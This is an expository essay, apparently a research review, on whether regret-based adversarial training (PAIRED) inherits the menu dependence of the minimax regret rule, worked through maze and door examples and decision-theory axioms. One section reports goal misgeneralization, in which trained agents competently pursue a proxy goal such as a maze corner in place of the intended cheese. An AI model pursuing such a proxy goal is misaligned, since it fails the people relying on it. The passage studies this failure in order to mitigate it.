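# Does regret-based adversarial training inherit the menu dependence of minimax regret?

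## How regret-based adversarial training works

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Regret-based adversarial training adds a second program, the adversary, which picks the training situations where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best result achievable in that situation. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* to train agents that cope with unfamiliar surroundings. It is a form of unsupervised environment design, their name for having an algorithm pick or generate the training situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the same method could help with a safety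 problem, agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal.

If the training worked perfectly, the agent would follow minimax regret, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The rule is menu-dependent: adding an option that nobody would pick can change which of the old options it selects, which violates the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whether the training inherits this property depends on what counts as an option in training.

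### Levels, policies and return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a maze on a 13-by-13 grid. A mouse starts on one square, a piece of cheese lies on another, and walls block some of the rest. Each arrangement of walls, starting square and cheese is a level, a fully specified training situation. The level space is the set of all levels the adversary may choose from.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent can observe, possibly with some randomness, and the policy class is the set of policies the agent could end up with. The return of a policy on a level is the total reward it earns there, with later rewards discounted. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, so if it takes $d$ steps its return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese at the end of three steps is worth 0.81 and cheese at the end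 of eleven steps about 0.35. If walls seal the cheese off completely, the return is 0 whatever the mouse does. (The experiments used $\gamma = 0.999$; 0.9 makes the differences easier to see.)

The standard way to train such a mouse is domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to maximise its average return over them. Each level is weighted by its frequency, so the agent can do very badly on a rare kind of maze and still have a nearly optimal average return. In adversarial training, an adversary changes the mix of levels as the agent learns. When the agent improves on one kind of maze, the adversary shifts to another where the agent still does badly.

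### Regret and the minimax regret rule

Write $U(p,t)$ for the return of policy $p$ on level $t$, and $P$ for the policy class. The regret of $p$ on $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(p,t) = \max_{q \in P} U(q,t) - U(p,t).$$

The first term is the benchmark return, the highest return that any policy in the class achieves on that level. It depends on the level and the class, but not on $p$. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest.

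In a small example, the mouse starts at a fork, three steps from the left room and five from the right, and cannot see into a room until it gets there. The cheese is in the left room on one level and in the right room on the other. The class holds two policies, left-first and right-first, and each walks back and tries the other room if the first one is empty. Left-first needs three steps if the cheese is on the left and eleven (three in, three back, five to the right room) if it is on the right. Right-first needs thirteen steps if the cheese is on the left and five if it is on the right.

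| | Cheese left | Cheese right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of left-first | 0.81 | 0.35 | |
| Return of right-first | 0.28 | 0.66 | |
| Benchmark return | 0.81 | 0.66 | |
| Regret of left-first | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Regret of right-first | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

Of these two policies, left-first has the lower maximum regret. The mouse can lower its maximum expected regret further by randomising. If it goes left first with probability 0.63, its expected regret is about 0.19 on either level. Randomising does not change the benchmarks, because an average of two returns cannot exceed the larger of them.

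### The game and its equilibrium

The rule describes one side of a two-player game. The agent picks a policy to minimize its expected regret, and the adversary picks a distribution over levels to maximize that regret. The game is zero-sum because one side gains exactly what the other loses. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

Always going left first cannot be part of an equilibrium at the fork. The adversary would respond by always putting the cheese on the right, and then the mouse would do better going right first. In equilibrium, the mouse goes left first with probability 0.63 and the adversary puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.37. The adversary's mix of levels is the least favourable distribution. Against it, going left first and going right first both earn an expected return of about 0.52, so the mouse gains nothing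 by changing.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) credits the statistician Abraham Wald with first interpreting minimax rules as equilibrium play in an imaginary game against Nature. It also points out that allowing or forbidding randomisation amounts to changing the order of moves. At the fork, an adversary that sees the coin land before placing the cheese can force the mouse to a regret of 0.31, while one that must place the cheese before the coin lands can force only 0.19.

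The tie at 0.52 reflects a general fact. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write Nature's payoff as $c(t) - U(p,t)$, where for minimax regret $c(t)$ is the benchmark return. The agent's choice has no effect on $c(t)$, so once the distribution over levels is fixed, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected return. The equilibrium policy therefore maximises expected return on the adversary's distribution of levels. This is convenient for training, since the agent can learn from plain reward and only the adversary's objective needs to include regret. Lim and Park add that the least favourable distribution depends on the criterion and on the class of available rules. It can therefore change with the policy class even when the levels stay the same.

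### Why the adversary maximises regret

A simpler adversary would look for the levels where the agent's return is lowest, which is equivalent to setting $c(t)$ to zero in Lim and Park's notation. The corresponding rule is maximin return, which picks the policy whose lowest return over all levels is highest. Several earlier adversarial training methods used this rule.

Minimising return causes problems when some level is impossible. If we add a third level to the fork, with the cheese behind solid walls, both policies earn 0 there. No level has a lower return, so a return-minimising adversary can do no better than to choose this one, where the mouse has nothing to learn. Both policies now have a worst return of 0, so maximin return cannot distinguish them. Regret on the sealed level is $0 - 0 = 0$, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose it. Maximin's failure here is an instance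 of what Puppe and Schlag (2006) call a central objection to the rule, that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs however low they are.

Dennis and colleagues give a starker case with two levels. Policy A earns 0 on both, and policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin return picks A because B's worst return is −1. Minimax regret picks B because its maximum regret is 1, while A's is 100. They also prove a more general result for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group.

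In practice, impossible levels come to dominate training under a return-minimising adversary. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper against such an adversary, which applied forces to its joints. At full strength, the adversary drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran return-minimising adversaries on their mouse maze. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's store were unsolvable, against about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner.

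### Protagonist, antagonist and generator

Regret has its own difficulty, which is that the benchmark return is usually unknown. For a small maze a program can compute the shortest path, but most tasks have no such shortcut. Dennis and colleagues got around this by training a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners:

- The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train.
- The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels.
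- The generator builds the levels, for instance by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.

In each round, the generator builds a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both play it. The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's return serves as an estimate of regret. The generator and the antagonist learn to maximize this difference, and the protagonist learns to minimize it. A maze with no route to the goal gives both agents a return of 0, so the generator gets no reward for building one. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. If faster solutions earn higher returns, the easiest of these mazes gives the generator the most reward. As the protagonist learns to solve the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

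Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy when the game is in equilibrium. They treat the generator and the antagonist as one player and assume that the pair responds optimally to the protagonist. In their tests on hand-designed mazes absent from training, PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

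Those results do not show that training reached the equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that it probably does not, because with neural networks on both sides the optimisation problem does not meet the conditions that the usual convergence results require. They prove that their own variant converges, but only to a point where neither side can improve much by small steps, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching a minimax regret policy. Regret-based training therefore yields minimax regret in the ideal case where it reaches equilibrium, but a trained agent may be some way from that policy.

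### The mouse that learns the wrong goal

Regret-based adversarial training is of interest for safety because of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal in new situations that only coincided with the intended one in training. In a maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), a mouse was trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and navigated competently to the corner.

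The reward in this experiment was correct, since the mouse earned it only for cheese. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the failure can happen even with a correct reward, and they distinguish it from a loss of skill. In their example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It got stuck and did nothing coherent when its view was flipped upside down. When its partner instead took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and accumulated negative reward, which is worse than getting stuck.

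Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, and whether training penalises pursuing it depends on the levels. If the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner has zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing when pursuing the proxy goal there reduces return under the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Suppose the cheese is nine steps away and the mouse walks to the corner without meeting it. Its return is 0 and the benchmark is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so its regret is 0.43. If such mazes make up 1% of a fixed training distribution, the mistake lowers the mouse's average return by 0.0043, which training can easily miss. An adversary free to choose the distribution can select only such mazes, so that the same mistake lowers average return by the full 0.43. A regret-maximising adversary should therefore keep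 placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

The proportion of distinguishing levels needed in training varies between tasks. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun, a platform game with a coin as the goal, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results. In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, domain randomization kept producing agents that sought the corner until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of training, while their regret-based methods worked at 1%.

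Regret is high wherever the mouse fails at something achievable, so the adversary does not have to be told that corners are the problem. But it must have access to the distinguishing levels, and the reward on them must be correct. An adversary that can only reuse mazes with the cheese in the corner will never find a distinguishing level.

### Options and states of the world

In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied decision rules for a player facing Nature rather than a strategic opponent. The player chooses from a menu of options, and Nature determines the state of the world. Dennis and colleagues apply this setup to training, with policies as the options and levels as the states. The menu in training consists of the policies that set the benchmark return.

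In the table for the fork, each row lists a policy's returns and each column is a level. Adding a policy can raise the benchmark on an existing level, which increases every old policy's regret there by the same amount, even if nobody would ever use the new policy. Adding a level doesn't change the existing regrets, but it gives each policy one more, which may be its largest.

The classical result about irrelevant options concerns adding rows to the decision table, which here are policies. Letting the adversary move the cheese adds columns, which are levels. Giving the antagonist a larger network may add a row, if it can then learn a policy that was out of reach before. Proving that minimax regret depends on its menu therefore does not by itself settle what happens when a designer widens the level space.

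## How adding a policy can change which policy is chosen

Independence of irrelevant alternatives limits how a choice may change when the menu grows. Write $C(M)$ for the set of options that a rule picks from a menu $M$, which has more than one member if options tie. Now add a second set of options, $N$. The axiom requires that

$$C(M \cup N) \cap M \in \{\,C(M),\ \varnothing\,\}.$$

Under this axiom, the rule may switch entirely to new options, but if it still chooses any old options, they must be the same ones as before. Lim and Park state the axiom this way, although they impose it only on a restricted class of options. Milnor's version, called row adjunction, applies to the rows of a decision table. If the rule chose row X and a new row Z is added, the rule may now choose only X or Z.

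Minimax regret breaks the axiom, and two levels and three policies are enough to show it.

### An example with three doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, A or B, in a room that looks the same on levels 1 and 2. The agent cannot tell which level it is on, so its policy amounts to a choice of door. Door A leads to a return of 10 on level 1 and 4 on level 2. Door B leads to 5 on level 1 and 8 on level 2. The benchmark returns are therefore 10 and 8. Policy A has its largest regret on level 2, where it earns 4 less than B. Policy B has its largest regret on level 1, where it earns 5 less than A. Minimax regret picks A because its largest regret is smaller.

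Now the designer unlocks a third door, C, which leads to 0 on level 1 and 10 on level 2.

| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | | 10 |

Adding door C raises the benchmark on level 2 from 8 to 10, which adds 2 to the regret of both old policies there. Level 2 was already A's worst case, so A's largest regret rises from 4 to 6. B's regret on level 2 rises from 0 to 2, but its largest regret is still 5, on level 1. C has a regret of 10 on level 1. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from A to B, even though the returns of A and B are unchanged and C is not chosen.

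Adding C changes the choice under minimax regret, but not under maximin return or a plain average. The worst returns of A, B and C are 4, 5 and 0, so maximin return picks B with or without C. If the two levels are equally likely, the average returns are 7, 6.5 and 5, so maximising the average picks A in both cases. Both rules score a policy using only its own row of the table. A regret score also depends on the highest entry in every column, which can come from any row.

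Adding a policy often doesn't change the choice. If door C had returned less than 9 on level 2, A's largest regret would have stayed below 5 and the rule would still have picked A. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) gives a table of three actions and three states in which the actions' largest regrets are 20, 9 and 12. The rule picks the action with a largest regret of 9, and it still does if either of the other two actions is removed.

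### Randomising does not remove the effect

The switch from A to B might look like a product of forcing the agent to commit to one door. Let the agent go through A with probability $p$ and through B otherwise. Its expected return is $5 + 5p$ on level 1 and $8 - 4p$ on level 2. With benchmarks $b_1$ and $b_2$, its expected regret is $b_1 - 5 - 5p$ on level 1 and $b_2 - 8 + 4p$ on level 2. The first falls as $p$ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at

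$$p = \frac{3 + b_1 - b_2}{9}.$$

Without C, the benchmarks are 10 and 8, so $p = 5/9$ and the expected regret is $20/9$ (about 2.2) on either level. With C, the benchmarks are 10 and 10, so $p = 1/3$ and the expected regret is $10/3$ (about 3.3).

In training, the change would happen roughly as follows. At $p = 5/9$, regret is $20/9$ on both levels, so the adversary is indifferent between them. Unlocking C raises the regret on level 2 to $38/9$ and leaves level 1 unchanged, so the adversary starts to play level 2 more often. B earns more than A on level 2, so the agent shifts towards B. This lowers its regret on level 2 and raises it on level 1 until both reach $10/3$. By then, the agent's expected return has dropped from about 7.8 to 6.7 on level 1 and risen from about 5.8 to 6.7 on level 2.

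It remains to check that no mixture including C does better. Suppose the adversary plays level 1 with probability $4/9$ and level 2 with probability $5/9$. The expected regrets of the three policies are then

$$A:\ \tfrac{5}{9}\cdot 6 = \tfrac{10}{3}, \qquad B:\ \tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{5}{9}\cdot 2 = \tfrac{10}{3}, \qquad C:\ \tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 10 = \tfrac{40}{9}.$$

The expected regret of any mixture of the three policies is an average of these numbers, so it is at least $10/3$, and strictly more if C has any weight. A mixture's regret on its worse level is at least its weighted average over the two levels, so no mixture has worst-case regret below $10/3$, and any mixture that achieves $10/3$ must give C no weight. The same weights confirm the solution without C, where A has expected regret $\tfrac{5}{9}\cdot 4 = \tfrac{20}{9}$ and B has $\tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 5 = \tfrac{20}{9}$.

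Randomising makes the shift gradual, but a smaller disturbance is enough to start it. Let door C return $h$ on level 2 instead of 10. An agent that must commit to one door stays with A until $h$ reaches 9, then switches to B. An agent that can randomise starts shifting from A to B as soon as $h$ exceeds 8. It goes through A with probability $p = (13 - h)/9$, which falls to about one in nine when $h$ is just under 12. It never goes through C in this range. Above 12, C returns more than A and B against the adversary's mix, and the agent begins to use it.

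### Savage, Chernoff and Milnor

Savage meant minimax regret as a repair to Wald's maximin rule. Lecture slides from the econometrics centre cemmap quote his complaint that Wald's rule was "ultra-pessimistic", which he thought was untrue of minimax regret. According to the slides, the statistician Herman Chernoff replied in 1954 that minimax regret sometimes violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, summarises Chernoff's worry as being that when someone narrows down a menu in stages, the final choice can depend on which options they strike out first. Whether that makes the rule irrational is still disputed. Chernoff's axioms were already circulating by 1951, when, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, the economist Leonid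 Hurwicz took his own axioms from one of Chernoff's discussion papers.

Milnor compared the competing rules by the axioms they satisfy, in a 1951 RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006) restate his axioms in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. The list below uses their terms and shows whether minimax regret satisfies each axiom.

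| Axiom | What it requires | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Within a menu, the ranking of options is complete and transitive | Keeps |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the options or the states changes nothing | Keeps |
| Domination | An option with a higher payoff in every state ranks higher | Keeps |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds along a converging sequence of tables holds in the limit | Keeps |
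| Column duplication | Listing a state twice changes nothing | Keeps |
| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as either | Keeps |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing | Keeps |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Breaks |

Column linearity is the axiom that separates minimax regret from maximin return. A practical example is a cost that the decision maker must pay whatever they do, which Savage (1972) considers in *Foundations of Statistics*. The cost lowers every payoff in a given state by the same amount, including the best one, so regret does not change. The choice under maximin return can change, however. If the agent gets a bonus of 10 on level 2 whether it takes door A or door B, the worst return of A becomes 10 while that of B is still 5, so the maximin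 choice switches from B to A.

Minimax regret satisfies column linearity but violates row adjunction because it measures each entry against the highest entry in its column. Adding a constant to a column shifts every entry equally, so the regrets stay the same. A new row, however, can raise the highest entry without changing the others, which increases the existing rows' regrets in that column and can change their ranking.

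An adjustment due to Chernoff, which Puppe and Schlag use in their proof, makes this easier to see. It changes the columns so that their highest entries are all equal. Regret is then a fixed number minus return, so minimax regret and maximin return agree. (Chernoff makes the adjustment by mixing the whole menu with a gamble that the choice cannot affect, but adding constants is simpler and shows the same thing.) With only doors A and B, the adjustment adds 2 to every return on level 2. The worst returns are then 6 for A and 5 for B, so minimax regret chooses A. With door C in the table, both columns already have a highest entry of 10, so no adjustment is needed. The worst returns are then 4 for A and 5 for B, so it chooses B. C changes the choice only by removing the 2-point adjustment that had raised A's worst return.

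Puppe and Schlag's main result shows that, under fairly mild conditions, no rule keeps both properties. They assume all the axioms in the table except the last two, and that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. Maximin return is then the only rule that satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak axiom about unavoidable gambles, which covers those that pay the same in every state. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies a weaker menu axiom and a strong axiom about unavoidable gambles, which covers those that pay differently in different states. A rule that satisfied the strong version of both axioms would also satisfy the weak versions, so it would have to be both maximin return and minimax regret. Those two rules disagree about doors A and B, so no such rule exists. Maximising the average over equally weighted levels satisfies both strong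 axioms, but it violates column duplication because a level listed twice counts double.

### Which additions are harmless

The weaker menu axiom identifies the additions that cannot upset a minimax regret choice. Let $P$ be the old policy class and $N$ the set of new policies, and suppose that on every level $t$

$$\max_{q \in N} U(q,t) \le \max_{q \in P} U(q,t).$$

If no new policy raises the best return on any level, the benchmark over $P \cup N$ equals the benchmark over $P$ on every level. The old policies' returns are also unchanged, so each keeps the same regret on every level and therefore the same largest regret. Let $v$ be the smallest of these largest regrets. If some new policy has a largest regret below $v$, the rule picks only new policies. Otherwise, the old policies that attain $v$ are still chosen, and no other old policy is. Those are the two outcomes that independence of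 irrelevant alternatives permits. The argument also covers randomised policies, because the expected regret of a mixture of old policies is an average of regrets that have not changed.

Minimax regret can choose a new policy even when adding it leaves the regrets of the existing policies unchanged. If we add a door D that returns 7 on both levels, the regrets of doors A and B stay the same, because A is still the best door on level 1, where it returns 10, and B is still the best on level 2, where it returns 8. D's own regrets are only 3 and 1, so if the agent has to commit to one door, minimax regret picks D. The choice changes because D has a lower maximum regret than A or B, and the axiom allows such a change.

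Door C is the opposite case. It is a poor choice for an agent that cannot tell the levels apart, but an agent that knew it was on level 2 would choose it. C therefore fits the usual description of menu dependence, in which an option that nobody would pick changes the choice, only when the agent does not know the level. An option that nobody would pick even after learning the level cannot change which option minimax regret selects.

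Decision theorists have stated this condition as an axiom under several names. Hayashi calls his version the irrelevance of ex-post dominated acts, where an act is an option described by its payoff in each state. One set of acts dominates another ex post if, in every state, some member of the first does at least as well as every member of the second. Under the axiom, adding the dominated set must not change which of the old acts are chosen, if any of them still are. Hayashi credits the idea to Milnor. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) brings this and several related models into one framework. Lim and Park use Stoye's version, the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, which requires the formula at the start of this section to hold whenever, in every state, at least one old option is among the best in the enlarged menu.

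Stoye's framework also keeps the full axiom for options that pay the same in every state. If a menu contains only such options, the benchmark is the same in every state and regret ranks the options by payoff, so adding another cannot reorder the rest. Lim and Park extend this to options whose payoff depends on the data the decision maker sees but not on the unknown state.

They also point out that, because the ranking of two options can depend on a third, a description of the rule has to start from choices out of whole menus rather than from a single preference order. In training, "A is better than B by minimax regret" is therefore true or false only relative to a specified policy class.

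### The effect does not need a perfect worst case

In real training, the adversary may not find the worst case, so it matters whether menu dependence disappears when the adversary is weaker. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a family of rules driven by regret. Each rule combines an option's regrets across states into one score and picks the option with the lowest score. Minimax regret uses the option's largest regret as its score. Two other rules in the family give the adversary less influence.

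One of them assigns a probability to each state, raises each regret to a power $\alpha$ and takes the average. With $\alpha = 1$, minimising this score is the same as maximising expected return, so the menu has no effect. As $\alpha$ grows, the rule approaches minimax regret. If the two levels are equally likely and door C is absent, A scores $4^\alpha/2$ and B scores $5^\alpha/2$, so A is chosen at every $\alpha$. With door C, A scores $6^\alpha/2$ and B scores $(5^\alpha + 2^\alpha)/2$. At $\alpha = 1$, A scores 3 and B scores 3.5, so A is still chosen. At $\alpha = 2$, A scores 18 and B scores 14.5, so B is chosen. The choice switches at about $\alpha = 1.37$, where the rule is still far from minimax regret.

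The second rule lets the adversary choose the mix of levels within limits. Suppose level 2 must make up between 40% and 60% of training. With C in the menu, the worst expected regret is $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$ for A and $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.8$ for B, so the rule picks A. If the limits are 30% and 70%, the worst expected regret is 4.2 for A and 4.1 for B, so the rule picks B. Without C, it picks A under either pair of limits. Limits like these arise when the adversary controls only part of the training mix and random levels make up the rest.

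If the limits narrow to a single distribution, the rule maximises expected return and no longer depends on the menu. Conversely, Stoye treats failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning that the decision maker has no single probability distribution over the states. Domain randomization uses a fixed distribution of levels, so it has no menu dependence in the ideal case where it finds the policy with the highest average return. An adversary with any freedom to choose the mix of levels can bring menu dependence back, though the 40% to 60% case shows that a little freedom may not change a particular choice.

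### What happens to the adversary's levels

The equilibrium policy maximises expected return on the adversary's levels, so those levels are a natural place to look for menu dependence. The least favourable distribution can change with the policy class and, as Lim and Park stress, is not a belief that the decision maker brings to the problem.

A change in the adversary's mix of levels is a poor test for menu dependence. Adding door C lowered the agent's probability of choosing A from $5/9$ to $1/3$, but the adversary's equilibrium weights stayed at $4/9$ and $5/9$. The agent mixes A and B only if those weights give both doors the same expected return, and C did not change the returns of either. With the harmless door D in place of C, the best mixture is $1/3$ on A and $2/3$ on D, which has an expected regret of 2 on each level, and the adversary plays each level half the time. (Against that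 mix, A and D both have an expected regret of 2, and B has 2.5.) D therefore changed the adversary's mix without violating the axiom. C violated the axiom but left the mix unchanged, so someone who logged only the mix of levels at the end of training would have missed the violation.

### What adds a policy in practice

The simplest way to add a policy is to give the agent a new action or tool. Door C could stand for a key, a web browser or permission to run code. The tool can affect the choice among the old policies if it allows a better return on some level than was possible before, even if using it blindly would be a bad idea.

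Widening the range of an existing action can also change which policy is chosen. Hayashi considers the options on a line between doing nothing, which yields 0 in both states, and a full commitment, which gains $a$ in one state and loses $b$ in the other. Minimax regret selects the fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the full commitment. Suppose running a motor at full power gains 1 on one level and loses 2 on another. Minimax regret then selects one third of full power. If the designer doubles the maximum power, the rule still selects one third of the maximum, which is now two thirds of the old maximum. That setting was already available before the change, but the rule selects it only because settings above the old maximum have been added, even though the agent uses none of them.

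The effect of enlarging the network is harder to interpret. A larger network may be able to represent a route through a complicated maze that the smaller one could not, which raises the benchmark on that maze and the regret of every old policy there. But it will usually also contain new policies that are good across many levels. If training settles on one of those, the change is like the one door D produced and does not show menu dependence. A difference between the policies that a small and a large network end up with is therefore weak evidence of menu dependence. Stronger evidence would require the larger network to end up with a different policy that the smaller one could also have learned.

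PAIRED measures regret against the antagonist's return, so a more skilled antagonist can change the protagonist's behaviour even when the protagonist's own options stay the same. Suppose the antagonist learns to use door C, which the protagonist cannot open. The regrets of A and B are the same as if both agents could open C, and the best mixture gave C no weight in that case, so the protagonist again puts a weight of $1/3$ on A. A learned antagonist brings further complications because its returns only estimate the benchmark.

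Removing a policy reverses the effect. A designer who notices that the trained agent never goes through door C might lock it as a precaution, or leave it out of the next version to simplify the interface. In the ideal case, a new agent trained without door C chooses A with probability $5/9$ again instead of $1/3$, and one that has to commit to a single door chooses A again instead of B.

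## Whether dependence on the menu is a fault

Locking a door that a trained agent never uses can change how often an agent trained afterwards uses the other doors. Chernoff thought that no reasonable rule would behave like this. In 1954 he described a case where minimax regret picks one of four strategies, but picks a different one when a strategy it had not picked is removed. He wrote that an undesirable strategy "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". The economist Charles Manski quotes the passage in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008) and points out that it is Chernoff's whole argument. Chernoff reported an intuition about reasonable rules but did not show that using minimax regret leaves anyone worse off.

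### The case against

The intuition is stronger when put in terms of information. In the three-door example, the agent's designers already know what A and B return on each level. When C is unlocked, they learn nothing new about A, B or which level the agent will face, and what they want does not change. If A was the better choice before, it is hard to see what could have made B better.

Savage wanted consistent choices because they allow people "to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones". With a menu-independent rule, someone can compare options two at a time and discard the loser. Minimax regret does not allow this shortcut. If we measure regret only within each pair of doors, A beats both B (largest regrets of 4 and 5) and C (6 and 10), and B beats C (2 and 5). Yet the rule picks B when all three doors are on the menu. A designer who trains several agents and compares them in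 pairs, keeping the better of each, may therefore end up with a different agent than if they had compared them all at once.

Menu dependence also gives some power to whoever sets the menu. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, imagine a buyer choosing between two cameras. The travel camera is worth 4 whether the buyer goes on safari or to the World Cup, and the sports camera is worth 2 on safari and 6 at the World Cup. Each has a maximum regret of 2. To sell more travel cameras, the vendor also offers an obsolete camera worth 3 on either trip. Decoys like this influence people. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung cite, 36% of participants chose a pen over six dollars in cash, but 46% of another group did so when an uglier pen was also on offer.

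A buyer who follows minimax regret would ignore the obsolete camera, because it is not the best choice for either trip. But the vendor could stock a specialist safari camera instead, worth 5 on safari and 0 at the World Cup. This raises the sports camera's largest regret to 3 and leaves the travel camera's at 2, so the buyer chooses the travel camera. The specialist camera goes unsold because its largest regret is 6. To sell sports cameras, the vendor could instead stock a camera worth 7 at the World Cup and 0 on safari.

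The designers usually set the menu in training, and they can already steer the agent through the reward and the levels. The greater danger is probably that they steer the agent by accident, for example by adding a tool that helps with one rare task.

### What the rule is for

One reply is that a choice should be judged against the best achievable result. Manski's lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* describe minimax regret as staying uniformly close to the optimal choice. Someone with that aim has a reason to care about door C, because opening it raises A's worst shortfall from 4 to 6.

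This reply is less convincing when the agent could not have met the standard. Only an agent that knew it was on level 2 would go through door C, and it is debatable whether an uninformed agent should change its behaviour because a better-informed agent has gained an option.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the smaller of two slices, but if the host adds a third slice larger than both, the guest takes the one they had turned down. These choices look inconsistent only to someone who doesn't know that the guest avoids the largest slice.

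A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's offer of tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest doesn't want the cocaine, but learns something about the host from the offer.

Of these two points, the one about objectives is the stronger defence of minimax regret. Switching from A to B makes sense if the aim is to stay close to the best result in every situation. The point about information doesn't apply to the doors, because opening C reveals nothing about the other two. It could apply to real training, since designers who give an agent a web browser probably expect it to meet tasks that need one. But that is information about which levels are likely, and a regret-maximising adversary ignores how likely a level is, so designers who want to use the information have to change the levels themselves.

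Stoye reads such switches as a sign of ambiguity, which makes the move from A to B look less like a mistake in reasoning. Designers who let an adversary choose the levels often cannot say how probable each level is, since they may not know what the agent will meet after deployment. But menu dependence can be avoided without probabilities, since maximin return does not need them either and picks B whether or not door C is there.

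### Judging a rule by its results

Manski rejects the demand for consistency across menus. He proposes a principle called respect for actuality, under which advice should promote welfare in the choice the decision maker actually faces. A farmer choosing between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good profit from one of those three. It doesn't matter whether the decision is consistent with what the farmer would have done with a different list of crops.

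Manski thinks only one requirement for choosing without known probabilities deserves universal acceptance. It rules out an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Doors A and B both meet this requirement, whether or not C is available. Manski regards minimax regret as one of several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options.

Another version of the farming example shows that good results don't always go with consistent choices. In a good year for corn, a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1. In a good year for soy, corn loses 1 and soy earns 2. Fallow land earns nothing. The farmer has three fields and must choose corn or soy in the first, soy or fallow in the second, and corn or fallow in the third. Choosing corn, soy and fallow is intransitive, since the farmer has taken corn over soy, soy over fallow and fallow over corn,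 but it earns a total of 1 in either kind of year. Choosing corn, fallow and fallow is transitive, and it earns 2 in a corn year and loses 1 in a soy year. That choice is a mistake, because corn, soy and corn would have earned more in both kinds of year, with 3 in a corn year and 0 in a soy year.

Manski still holds this view. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) say they aim to raise the welfare a decision maker achieves. They contrast their approach with theories that value consistency across hypothetical choices "as a virtue per se".

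This answers the charge of inconsistency but gives no positive reason to prefer minimax regret. Results alone don't determine which of the doors is the better choice, since A is better by 5 on level 1 and B is better by 4 on level 2. The principle is also harder to apply to training. The farmer's menu depends on what the land will grow, whereas an agent's menu depends partly on its designers, who decide how large the network is and which tools the antagonist may use. Telling them to respect the actual menu doesn't settle whether it should include an option that only the antagonist can use.

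### When earlier options are gone

Manski's argument is mainly about one-time choices. When choices come in sequence, each step closes off some options, and a person using minimax regret has to decide whether to still count those options when calculating regret. Halpern and Leung (2016) show in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that this decision can change what the person does.

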